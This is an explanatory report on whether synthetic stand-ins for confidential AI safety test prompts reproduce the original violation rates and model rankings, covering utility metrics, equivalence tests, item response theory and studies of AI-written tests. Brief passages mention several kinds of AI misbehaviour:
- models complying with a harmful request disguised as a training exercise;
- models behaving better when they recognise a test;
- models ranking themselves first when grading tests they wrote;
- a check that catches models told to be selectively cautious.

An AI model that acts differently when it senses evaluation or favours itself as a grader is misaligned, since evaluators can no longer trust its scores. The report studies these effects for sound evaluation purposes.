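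All six checks ranked the three methods better than chance. The study's test statistic would average 360 for random rankings and reach 420 if a check ranked the methods correctly every time. On the main measure of prediction accuracy, the six checks scored between 384 and 398. The highest score came from the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The pMSE scored 390. Combining five of the checks into one ranking raised the score only to 400.

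This is good evidence that a general check can help an agency choose between synthesis methods for this type of prediction. It does not show that the top-ranked file is accurate enough to use, because one file would rank first even if all three were poor.

Newer methods estimate a density ratio, which compares how common each kind of record is in the two files. For a record with values *x*, it is:

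*r*(*x*) = *p*_obs(*x*)/*p*_syn(*x*)

The ratio is the density of such records in the confidential data divided by their density in the synthetic data. A ratio of 2 means the synthetic file has half as many such records as it should, and a ratio of 0.5 means it has twice as many. The pMSE is a special case, because in files of equal size the classifier's estimate *p* implies a density ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*. The newer methods estimate the ratio directly with flexible functions that the software can tune automatically, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which relationships the classifier should include.

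Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren (2024), in *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data*, compared these methods on simulated data in which one variable had a curved relationship with another. The worst of their three syntheses preserved only the average and spread of each variable, the second added correlations, and the best also included the curve. The table shows, for data with five variables, how often each method ranked all three correctly. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

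| Records in each file | Density ratio, smooth function | Density ratio, nearest neighbours | pMSE, tree | pMSE, logistic without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 86% | 35% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 16% |

The simplest logistic classifier did no better than guessing, however much data it had, because it can't detect correlations or curves. The density-ratio methods were nearly perfect with 1,000 records but much less reliable with 100.

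A density ratio also shows where a synthetic file is wrong. Volker and colleagues tried this on the US Current Population Survey, in which many people pay no property tax and receive no social security payments. The ratios showed that a smooth model failed to reproduce all these zeros and generated far too few people with social security payments of around $12,000. Modelling the zeros separately cut the overall discrepancy score from 0.405 to 0.104.

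The smooth method is less informative about rare records. It has little data on them, so it pulls its estimates towards zero, and errors can go unnoticed. Volker and colleagues see a benefit for privacy, since a very high ratio could reveal where an unusual person's record lies. But in a safety test, the rare items may cause most of the failures.

### Comparing sets of test prompts

A prompt is text, without columns for age or income, so an evaluator has to turn it into numbers before measuring similarity. Some of these are easy to obtain, such as the prompt's length, language and the category of harm it concerns. To compare meanings, the evaluator can use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

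*SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous requests in six scientific fields, used both approaches. GPT-4.1 sorted the requests into risk categories, and an embedding model mapped them alongside two older benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongReject. The new requests covered a much broader area, most of which contained no older ones. They were spread unevenly across the categories because some combinations are rare. Chemistry questions, for example, rarely involve fraud or sexual content, and the researchers thought forcing such cases would produce contrived prompts. A stand-in should likewise copy the proportions of the confidential set, even if they are unbalanced.

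Categories are a coarse basis for comparison. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped the prompts from several benchmarks into six clusters by their embeddings and found that the benchmarks emphasized different harms. The clusters were distinct but overlapped, with a silhouette score of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete separation. *HarmProfile* (2026) applied a similar method to models' harmful answers and found that answers about privacy or hate formed tight groups, while answers about fraud or other illicit activity were more spread out. If prompts follow the same pattern, two sets with equal numbers of fraud prompts could still contain quite different kinds of fraud.

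An evaluator can also calculate a pMSE by training the classifier on embeddings, but most safety benchmarks are too small to do this in the simplest way. The embedding model used for *SoSBench* produces 768 numbers for each text. With 400 prompts in each set, a logistic classifier would have almost as many coefficients as prompts, and it could perfectly separate even two random halves of the same benchmark. The evaluator therefore needs to compress the embeddings first or test the classifier on prompts held out of training.

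### Similar prompts can differ in difficulty

An embedding mostly reflects what a prompt is about. A plain request for a phishing email and the same request presented as a staff training exercise have much the same subject, but a model may refuse the first and comply with the second. Two sets can therefore match in length, topic and hazard category and still produce different violation rates.

A general check is especially weak when a few items cause most of the failures. Suppose that 20 of 400 confidential prompts use an elaborate disguise, and a model fails on exactly those 20, giving a violation rate of 5%. On a synthetic set of 400 prompts that covers the same subjects without the disguises, the rate is 0%. Even a classifier that recognised every disguised prompt would raise the pMSE by only about 0.006, because the other 780 prompts in the combined set look the same. With 56 coefficients,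 the expected pMSE from chance alone is 0.0086, so the ratio would be less than 2 and the synthetic set would look excellent despite missing every failure.

A poor similarity score can also lead evaluators to reject a synthetic set that is good enough. Suppose the confidential prompts come from real users and are full of typing errors, and the synthetic prompts ask for the same things in tidy sentences. A classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly, giving a pMSE close to the maximum of 0.25. But if typing errors have little effect on how models respond, the violation rates will barely change and the models will keep the same order. The ranking can stay the same even if the synthetic prompts are harder or easier, as long as the change affects all the models in a similar way. The difference in style does matter if a model behaves better because it recognises the tidy prompts as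 a test.

The evaluator could correct the typing errors before comparing the sets, which would give a more useful score. But this assumes that typing errors don't affect the models, and the only way to find out is to run models on both versions.

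## How is a synthetic set checked against the conclusion it must support?

The most direct method is to run the intended analysis on both the synthetic and the confidential data and compare the results. Statisticians call this a test of specific utility. In an AI safety test, the analysis usually calculates a violation rate, so the evaluator scores several reference models on both sets. The two results must be close enough for the decision that depends on them, including for models that were not used to build the synthetic set.

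### Two measures of agreement

Suppose a regression estimates the same coefficient, with a 95% confidence interval, from the private file and from the synthetic one. Snoke and colleagues compare the results in two ways.

Confidence interval overlap is the share of each interval that the other one covers, averaged over the two. Let *W*₁ be the width of the confidential interval, *W*₂ the width of the synthetic one and *L* the length they have in common:

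overlap = ½(*L*/*W*₁ + *L*/*W*₂)

*L* is the lower of the two upper limits minus the higher of the two lower limits. If there is a gap between the intervals, both *L* and the overlap are negative. *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data* (2022) counts negative overlaps as zero when it averages them, so a small gap is treated the same as a large one.

The standardised difference is the distance between the two estimates, *b*₁ and *b*₂, in units of the confidential estimate's standard error:

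standardised difference = |*b*₁ − *b*₂|/SE₁

A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so if the two intervals have the same width, their overlap is 1 − d/3.92, where d is the standardised difference.

Even a correct synthesis doesn't get a perfect score, because its records are a fresh random draw. With as many synthetic records as real ones, a correct synthesis would have a median standardised difference of about 0.67 and a median overlap of about 0.83, which are realistic targets for a good synthetic file.

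### The Scottish Health Survey experiment

Snoke and colleagues tested whether general checks predict specific ones, using records of 8,721 people from the 2013 Scottish Health Survey. The file had 15 variables, including age, income, smoking and two questionnaire scores for mental health. They synthesised it in three ways, using a chain of regression models, a chain of classification trees, and separate random draws for each variable, which destroy every relationship between variables. They then ran four regressions from a published report on mental health, modelling each score separately for men and women.

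The table first shows the pMSE ratio, which is the general check based on how well a classifier separates the two files. It then shows the median overlap for each regression, with the median standardised difference in parentheses.

| Check | Regression synthesis | Tree synthesis | Separate random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMSE ratio, classifier using single variables | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| pMSE ratio, classifier using pairs of variables | 1.05 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
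| pMSE ratio, tree classifier | 1.01 | 0.93 | 2.47 |
| Wellbeing score, men | 0.70 (1.38) | 0.67 (1.45) | 0.59 (1.89) |
| Wellbeing score, women | 0.87 (0.49) | 0.66 (1.59) | 0.28 (2.80) |
| General health score, men | 0.82 (0.79) | 0.75 (1.39) | 0.53 (1.99) |
| General health score, women | 0.82 (0.86) | 0.61 (1.81) | 0.48 (2.23) |

The classifier that used pairs of variables ranked the three methods in the same order as all four regressions did, although the top two were nearly tied for men's wellbeing. The other two classifiers rated the tree synthesis slightly above the regression synthesis, even though it did worse in all four regressions.

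The general checks were much less informative about the size of the errors. All the ratios for the tree synthesis were far below 10, the usual limit for a good file, but its standardised differences were more than twice the typical value for a correct synthesis. The separate random draws had an overlap of 0.59 in one regression and 0.28 in another, and no single score for the whole file could have predicted both.

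Even a file with no real relationships in it scored a respectable-sounding overlap of 0.59, probably because many of the true coefficients are close to zero and scrambled data produce coefficients close to zero too. An overlap score therefore needs a baseline. *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data* uses random samples of the real records, and an AI evaluator could use random samples of the confidential prompts.

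### What to compare in an AI test

In an AI test, each reference model's violation rate takes the place of a regression coefficient. The evaluator runs every reference model on both sets, with the same settings and scoring rule, and compares:

- the level of each model's violation rate
- the ranking of the models
- the direction of change, for instance whether a round of safety training that lowers the rate on one set also lowers it on the other
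- the rate in each hazard category, such as fraud or self-harm
- the decision, meaning whether each model passes or fails at the threshold in use

A stand-in can do well on one of these and badly on another. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI models to build short, cheap substitutes for two expensive coding tests. The check was of the same kind, although these weren't safety tests and the aim was to save money. Ten reference models had scores on each substitute and its original.

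For SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repair tasks, the substitute built by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest to the original scores, with an average error of 3 percentage points. But it put 43% of pairs of models in the right order, which is worse than guessing. Claude Opus 4.7's substitute had the highest rank correlation with the original (0.59), but it overstated scores by 22 points on average and shrank the differences between models to about a quarter of their real size.

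Errors in different categories can also cancel out. Suppose a model fails 1% of the confidential fraud prompts and 3% of the confidential self-harm prompts, but 3% and 1% of the synthetic ones. If the categories are the same size, the overall failure rate is 2% on both sets, yet a developer relying on the synthetic set would work on fraud when the model's larger problem is self-harm. Comparing rates by category would reveal the error, but it takes far more prompts than comparing overall rates. If 1,200 synthetic prompts cover ten categories equally, a model with a true failure rate of 2% in a given category has about a 9% chance of showing no failures there.

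### A worked example of a false pass

Suppose a developer will release only models with a violation rate below 1.5%. One model violates its policy on 2.0% of 12,000 confidential prompts and on 1.2% of 1,200 synthetic ones.

| | Confidential set | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 0.128 | 0.314 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.75% to 2.25% | 0.58% to 1.82% |
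| Decision at a 1.5% limit | Fail | Pass |

The intervals overlap by only 0.067 percentage points, between 1.75% and 1.82%. This is 13% of the confidential interval and 5% of the synthetic one, for an average overlap of about 9%. The standardised difference is 0.8/0.128, or about 6.3. Both measures clearly indicate a problem, and the synthetic set produces a false pass.

Neither measure is ideal here, because the two sets differ so much in size. The standardised difference of 6.3 leaves out the noise in the synthetic result. With both standard errors included, the gap is 2.4 standard errors, which is still evidence of a real difference, but much weaker evidence.

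Overlap has the opposite flaw, since using a smaller synthetic set can increase it. If the model had violated its policy on 6 of 500 synthetic prompts, the rate would still be 1.2%, but the interval would run from 0.25% to 2.15%. The overlap would rise to 51%, even though the smaller set gives weaker evidence.

The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.82%, so the developer could have avoided this false pass by requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit. But that rule works here only because the synthetic set is small. With 12,000 synthetic prompts and the same rate, the interval would be 1.0% to 1.4%, and the model would pass. More prompts reduce random error but don't correct for a stand-in that is too easy. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in with 1,200 prompts would give this model a score of 1.5% or less about one time in eight by chance.

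These intervals are also too narrow if the results vary more than the simple formula assumes. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that this often happens when evaluators repeat a test, especially with AI agents. Near-identical synthetic prompts have a similar effect, because a model that fails one will probably fail the rest.

### Why a high rank correlation can hide the error

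A stand-in that understates every violation rate by the same proportion still ranks the models perfectly, and it may also get most of the decisions right. Suppose it always understates the rate by 40%, and the reference models have confidential rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Only the 2% model would falsely pass, because an error of this size causes a false pass only when the true rate is between the 1.5% limit and 2.5%. An evaluator who wants to detect false passes needs reference models close to the limit, since very safe and very unsafe models will nearly always get the right decision even from a poor stand-in.

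High rank correlations are also common between tests that measure different things. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a correlation of 0.7 between a stand-in and a confidential set may show little more than that both separate strong models from weak ones.

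The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that agreement was lower among models of similar rank than among models chosen at random. They recommend reporting agreement both for the whole range of models and for small groups of neighbouring models. If a stand-in will help choose between two leading models, the relevant measure is agreement among close competitors.

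### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between the two sets doesn't show that they agree, though it is a common mistake to conclude that it does. With 6 violations in 500 synthetic prompts, the gap between the synthetic rate of 1.2% and the private rate of 2.0% is only 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level, yet the model still gets a false pass. The easiest way to make a synthetic set pass this test is to make it smaller, because differences are harder to detect in small samples.

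An equivalence test presumes that the synthetic set is not an adequate stand-in unless the data show that it is. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator declares a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the synthetic and private rates. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the synthetic rate is lower than the private rate by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is higher by the margin or more. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed only when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

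Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points. In the original example, with 1,200 synthetic prompts, the difference is −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.36 to −0.24, so the stand-in fails. It would fail even if the model had scored 2.0% on both sets, because the interval would then be about ±0.7. The evaluator would need about 15,000 synthetic prompts to have an 80% chance of passing when the two sets are equally difficult.

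Pairing can reduce this cost. If each synthetic prompt is a rewrite of a particular confidential one, the evaluator can compare the results pair by pair. The number of pairs required is about

*n* = (2.93/*m*)² × *d*

where *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of pairs on which the model gets different results. If the model behaves differently on 1% of the pairs, a margin of 0.5 points needs about 3,400 pairs. Rewrites also reveal more about the confidential prompts than independently written ones do, so the saving comes at a price in secrecy.

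Developers rarely meet this standard in the related field of model compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed AI model, which is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. In an experiment with 1,000 maths problems, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart but got different results on about 18% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. But that many problems would give only about a 60% chance of passing both tests needed to show equivalence. Reaching the intended 80% would take about 3,800.

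The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points and finds the two language versions equivalent for all 12 models tested. For four of those models, a separate test on paired puzzles also found a statistically significant difference of up to 4.8 points. Both findings can be true because a real difference can be too small to matter. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but it would be useless for a safety test with a 1.5% limit.

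Evaluators also have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies AI models that grade other models' answers, reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have met. It correctly treats these margins as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

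The margin used to approve a stand-in also affects how low a model must score on it. If the stand-in may understate the confidential rate by up to 0.5 points, a model must score below 1.0%, less an allowance for random error, to support a claim that its confidential rate is below 1.5%. A wider margin therefore makes a stand-in easier to approve but harder for models to pass. This assumes that the stand-in's error will be no larger for a new model than it was for the reference models.

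### Choosing the reference models

Raab and colleagues warn against tuning a synthetic file to one analysis, and the same warning applies to tuning it to particular reference models. The builders of a synthetic set can match those models' scores almost perfectly by keeping only the prompts on which the models behave as they did on the confidential set. That match doesn't show whether the synthetic set will score other models accurately, so the final check should use models that played no part in building it.

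Zhu and colleagues let each AI builder see the original scores of seven models and revise its test to match them, but withheld the scores of three others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 14 of 20 pairs among the seven models, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included at least one of the other three. Random guessing would have got about 11 of those 22 right.

Collecting new answers from the same models used to build a synthetic set can reveal overfitting. While building its own substitute, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting three kinds of score, and its accuracy on the seven visible models rose from 65% to 75% of pairs. On new answers from those models, the version it submitted got 55% of pairs right.

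The held-out models should include some from families with no members used to build the synthetic set. One of the three in this study, Kimi K2.6, was closely related to Kimi 2.5, which was used. Held-out models also stop being an independent check if the evaluator keeps revising the synthetic set until its results on them agree with those from the private data, because the set has then been fitted to them.

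A new model's score is hardest to predict when the model is stronger than all the reference models, as new models often are. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from no more than 50 of its items, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. When the new models resembled the reference models, a simple regression on a random sample of items cut the average error by 37% compared with using the sample's average score as the prediction. When the new models were better than all the reference models, most methods, including that regression, did not reliably beat the sample's average.

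The plain average remained accurate because it was based on a random sample of the real items and required no assumptions about the model. A synthetic set depends on a pattern seen in the reference models, and that pattern may not hold for other models.

Even without this problem, a small group of similar models is weak evidence. If ten independent reference models all get the right decision, the true rate of wrong decisions could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 59 models with no errors.

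Related models provide even less information. If the stand-in's errors have a correlation of 0.8 between any two models, ten models provide about as much information about its average error as 1.2 independent ones. Ten versions of one company's chatbot may have had nearly the same safety training and so fail on the same prompts.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from a wide range of sizes, designs and training methods. With small samples, the rank correlation between the same two benchmarks could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models are sampled. *Anchor Points* (2023), a study of how to predict benchmark results from a few items, also finds that reference models from several families give the best predictions for new models, although unusual models remain hard to predict. Testing ten models is enough to expose a bad stand-in,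 but ten is far too few to show that false passes are rare.

### Item response theory and linking

A synthetic set that is consistently easier than the private set may still be useful if the evaluator can convert its scores to the private set's scale. Examination boards face a similar problem when students take different versions of a test. They usually use item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty separately from each student's ability. In a safety test, the AI model takes the place of the student, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

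Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, applied this method to 192 models and eight public safety benchmarks. They used the two-parameter model, in which the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. *P*, the probability of a safe response, is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If *a* = 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it does so 12% of the time.

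Because each item has its own difficulty, the method can put models on a common scale even if they answered different items. This makes it possible to link a stand-in to a confidential set:

1. Run the reference models on both sets, and estimate one ability for each model and a difficulty and discrimination for each item.
2. Run a new model on the stand-in alone and estimate its ability from the results.
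3. Use that ability to calculate the chance of a safe response to every confidential item.
4. Average those chances to predict the model's violation rate on the confidential set.

Suppose all items in the false-pass example discriminate equally (*a* = 1) and items within each set are equally difficult. The two violation rates then imply that the confidential items are harder by 0.52 units. A limit of 1.5% on the confidential set corresponds to about 0.9% on the stand-in, so the model that scored 1.2% would correctly fail. The evaluator could publish this conversion without revealing any confidential prompts. But the estimate comes from one model, and other reference models would have to show about the same shift before anyone could rely on it.

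Linking also requires both sets to measure the same ability, which a benchmark's label does not reliably show. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Five of the benchmarks are supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of those, including HarmBench, fell under refusal strictness. Of the other two, Do-Not-Answer grouped with a test of truthfulness and AdvBench with a test of health questions.

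The researchers consider it well established that there are at least two abilities, but they are cautious about the exact number. AdvBench and the health test may have grouped together partly because they were the only two benchmarks scored by searching the replies for fixed phrases. This is another reason to use the same scoring rule on a stand-in as on the confidential set.

The study tested predictions for unseen models, though it didn't link a synthetic set to a private one. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers estimated the item parameters from 75% of the models and made predictions for the rest. A test of just 25 items recovered the ranking on refusal strictness with a correlation of 0.94. Its typical error was 0.047 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, or nearly 5 percentage points. That is impressive for such a short test, but the error is far too large for a decision at a 1.5%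 limit. The unseen models were also a random selection from the same pool, which is the easier case in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Item response theory needs many more reference models than a simple comparison of scores does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated each item's discrimination in each half. With the standard method, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%. An evaluator with ten reference models could estimate an overall shift in difficulty, but could not reliably estimate parameters for thousands of items.

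The method also cannot detect differences between models from items on which they all got the same result. The researchers removed such items before the analysis. These items could matter a great deal in a release decision, because a new model may be the first to fail a prompt that every reference model handled safely.

The fitted model can at least flag a new model that behaves unusually. If a model fails easy items but passes difficult ones, its pattern of answers is improbable even if its total score looks normal. The researchers tested this by instructing models to be extra cautious on some or all HarmBench prompts. With a 10% false alarm rate, the check caught at least 90% of cases where models were told to be cautious on only some prompts, but only 35% of cases where they were told to be cautious on all of them. A warning is a good reason not to trust the converted score, but the conversion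 can still be wrong when there is no warning.

The common scale is also relative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which links many capability tests in a similar way, sets one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and measures everything else relative to it. Its estimates vary somewhat with the choice of that benchmark and are sensitive to which other benchmarks are included. An evaluator who places a stand-in on a common scale should therefore repeat the calculation with different reference models and subsets of items, and check whether any pass becomes a fail.

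## Do tests written by AI give the same results as tests written by people?

AI-written tests are usually easier than human-written ones, so models score too well on them. These tests often rank models in roughly the right order, but the ranking becomes unreliable when the models are similar in ability or when one of them wrote the test. The clearest comparisons come from outside safety, in fields such as reading comprehension and web search, where researchers have run the same systems on human-written and AI-written versions of a test. An easier safety test would produce too few violations, so an unsafe model could pass.

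### GPT-4's versions of two reading tests

In CondaQA and DROP, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers questions about it. CondaQA tests whether the model understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic. Many questions come in bundles, and the model gets credit for a bundle only if it answers every question in it correctly. For example, in one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In a slightly edited version, only the car survives. The model has to work out for each version whether he could still use the guitar.

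Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for passages from CondaQA and DROP. The model produced few valid questions when given the original instructions for human workers, so the researchers split the task into small steps. They had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One of the researchers judged 73% of the final CondaQA questions and 89% of the final DROP questions valid.

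Other experts thought the AI's questions were at least as good as the human-written originals. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared the two in random order and judged 65% of the AI's CondaQA questions valid, against 58% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%.

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid AI-written items on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They then tested five models on both the AI-written and human-written versions. The DROP score measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the correct answer. The other columns give the percentage of questions or bundles that each model got right.

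| Model | DROP, human | DROP, AI | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, AI | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |

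On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points, but their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, the gains were smaller and the ranking changed completely. GPT-4o went from last to first on single questions, and Llama went from first to last on bundles.

The CondaQA reshuffle is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply only 43 or 44 bundles in each version, so Llama's fall of 15 points amounts to about six bundles. A partial explanation for the DROP gap is that the people who wrote DROP's questions had to come up with ones an older AI model couldn't answer, while Gill and colleagues didn't require this of GPT-4-Turbo.

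Even where the models' order stayed the same, no single correction would recover the original scores. On DROP, o3-mini's shortfall from a perfect score fell by 65%, from 25.7 points to 9.1, while Qwen's fell by 43%. If a safety test became easier to the same extent as DROP did for o3-mini, a model with a true violation rate of 4% would appear to have a rate of 1.4%, below the 1.5% limit in the earlier example of a false pass.

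### When the ranking survives

An older study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), found that agreement between real and synthetic test results varies widely by task. Six language models wrote synthetic versions of six datasets after seeing a few real examples from each, then took both the real and synthetic tests.

Synthetic and real results agreed best on SNIPS, a simple test that asks which of seven things a user wants to do. The scores were almost the same, and the two rankings of the six models had a correlation of 0.94. On ATIS, a similar test with 17 types of airline enquiry, the rankings agreed equally well, but the synthetic scores were typically off by about 24 percentage points. When the task was to find and classify names in political text, the rank correlation was 0.94 on one measure and 0.20 on another. Maheshwari and colleagues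 conclude that synthetic tests work better for simple tasks than for complex ones. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so some of the variation in these correlations may be due to chance.

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have more experience with this problem. They compare search systems on a test collection, a set of queries with judgments of how relevant each document is to each query. People traditionally wrote the queries and made the judgments, but language models can now do both.

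Systems usually rank in a similar order whether AI or people write the tests. Rankings from *SynDL* (2024), a large synthetic collection, agreed with those from human judgments at a Kendall's tau of 0.86. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, so 0.86 means that 93% of pairs of systems were in the same order. *STCALIR* (2026), which introduces a collection for Algerian law, cites values from 0.72 to 0.91 for AI-written collections. At 0.72, about one pair in seven is in the wrong order. *STCALIR* also notes that people still had to remove poor queries from a fully synthetic collection.

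Absolute scores are much less reliable. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied a collection with 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones, and had both people and GPT-4 judge the documents. They estimate that, on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's more generous judgments raised a system's score by 0.21 and that queries written by GPT-4 raised it by another 0.06. An evaluator can avoid the larger error, which came from the judge, by using the same scoring rule on the confidential set and the stand-in.

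Whether synthetic and human tests agree also depends on how the systems being compared differ. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested chatbots that look up passages in a set of documents before they answer. For each of four document sets, it compared about 100 questions written by GPT-4o with about 100 written by people. In one experiment, all the chatbots used the same language model but retrieved different numbers of passages. The synthetic and human rankings agreed fairly well, with an average tau between 0.67 and 0.84 on the main measures of answer quality. In the other experiment, the chatbots retrieved passages in the same way but used different language models. The synthetic and human rankings often disagreed, and in some cases they were closer to being reversed than to matching.

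These correlations are rough because each experiment had only four or five chatbots, but the difference between them has a plausible explanation. GPT-4o's questions were more specific than the human ones, and a single passage was usually enough to answer them. Such a change affects different language models in different ways, but it tends to raise or lower the scores of chatbots built on the same model together. A developer comparing two settings of its own model can therefore trust a synthetic ranking more than a regulator comparing models from several companies can.

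In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluate one another without a fixed test. Their rankings correlated with well-known mathematics and programming benchmarks at 0.71 to 0.93. The lower end of that range is unimpressive, since Epoch AI found that ordinary benchmarks on different subjects often correlate about as strongly.

### Models do well on tests they wrote

Maheshwari and colleagues devised a "bias factor" to measure whether a model has an advantage on its own test. A raw comparison of scores would be misleading because some models write easier tests than others. They therefore start from a model's lead on a test, which is its score minus the average score of all the models:

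bias factor = (lead on its own test) − (average lead on tests that other models wrote)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on the test it wrote, where the average is 0.70, so its lead is 0.10. On the other models' tests, it scores 0.05 below average. Its bias factor is 0.10 − (−0.05) = 0.15. A bias factor of zero would mean that the model does equally well relative to the others no matter which model wrote the test.

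The study's definition is often useful, but its results give little support to its main claim about bias, that smaller models favour their own data. The researchers tested a large and a small model from each of three families. The smaller Mixtral model had an average bias factor of 0.061, compared with 0.016 for the larger one. In the GPT family, the larger model had the higher factor. The published average for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six results. The correct average is about −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama model's. Even the Mixtral result depends mostly on one dataset of tweets, where the smaller model's factor was 0.223. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.030 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger one.

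Later studies show that large models have the same problem. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. Each model graded the translations of the texts it had written, and each ranked itself first.

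Grading caused much of this bias, but writing the test also contributed. When Claude both wrote and graded the test, it ranked itself about 0.55 places higher, out of three, than the other models ranked it. When an independent program graded instead, the gap fell to 0.09 for Claude, but only from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1. In a separate test with chatbot questions in English, the gap was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. The bias may therefore matter less for an English safety test than for one that covers many languages.

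In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written tests with human benchmarks and tried to find why models score higher on tests they wrote themselves. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. A model that was average on a human mathematics test would typically score 10% above average on its own version. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the advantage was 6%.

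The researchers then changed one part of the tests at a time. Each model reworded human questions, answered them, or wrote questions that another model reworded and answered. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% on the other test. The choice of subject matter accounted for 18% and 11%, and wording style for 15% and 9%. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators in part of this experiment, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy.

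A human-written benchmark can be less trustworthy than an AI-written one. Yuan and colleagues found that some models scored lower on AI-written tests than on a public human-written benchmark because they had seen the benchmark during training, which inflated their scores on it. This is less likely with a confidential test set, but still possible.

### When synthetic data beat scarce real data

Synthetic data can give a more accurate result than real data when real data is scarce. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) presents 3S Testing, a method that uses synthetic data to test prediction models that work on tables of data, such as medical or financial records. A model's overall accuracy can hide poor results for a minority group, but a test set may contain hardly anyone from that group. In one of the paper's examples, only two people had a particular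 combination of age and race.

The method trains a generative model on the whole real test set, uses it to generate many more records for the small group, and measures the prediction model's accuracy on those records. The researchers checked the results against a much larger set of held-back real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with synthetic data and 20.3 points with the real test set alone.

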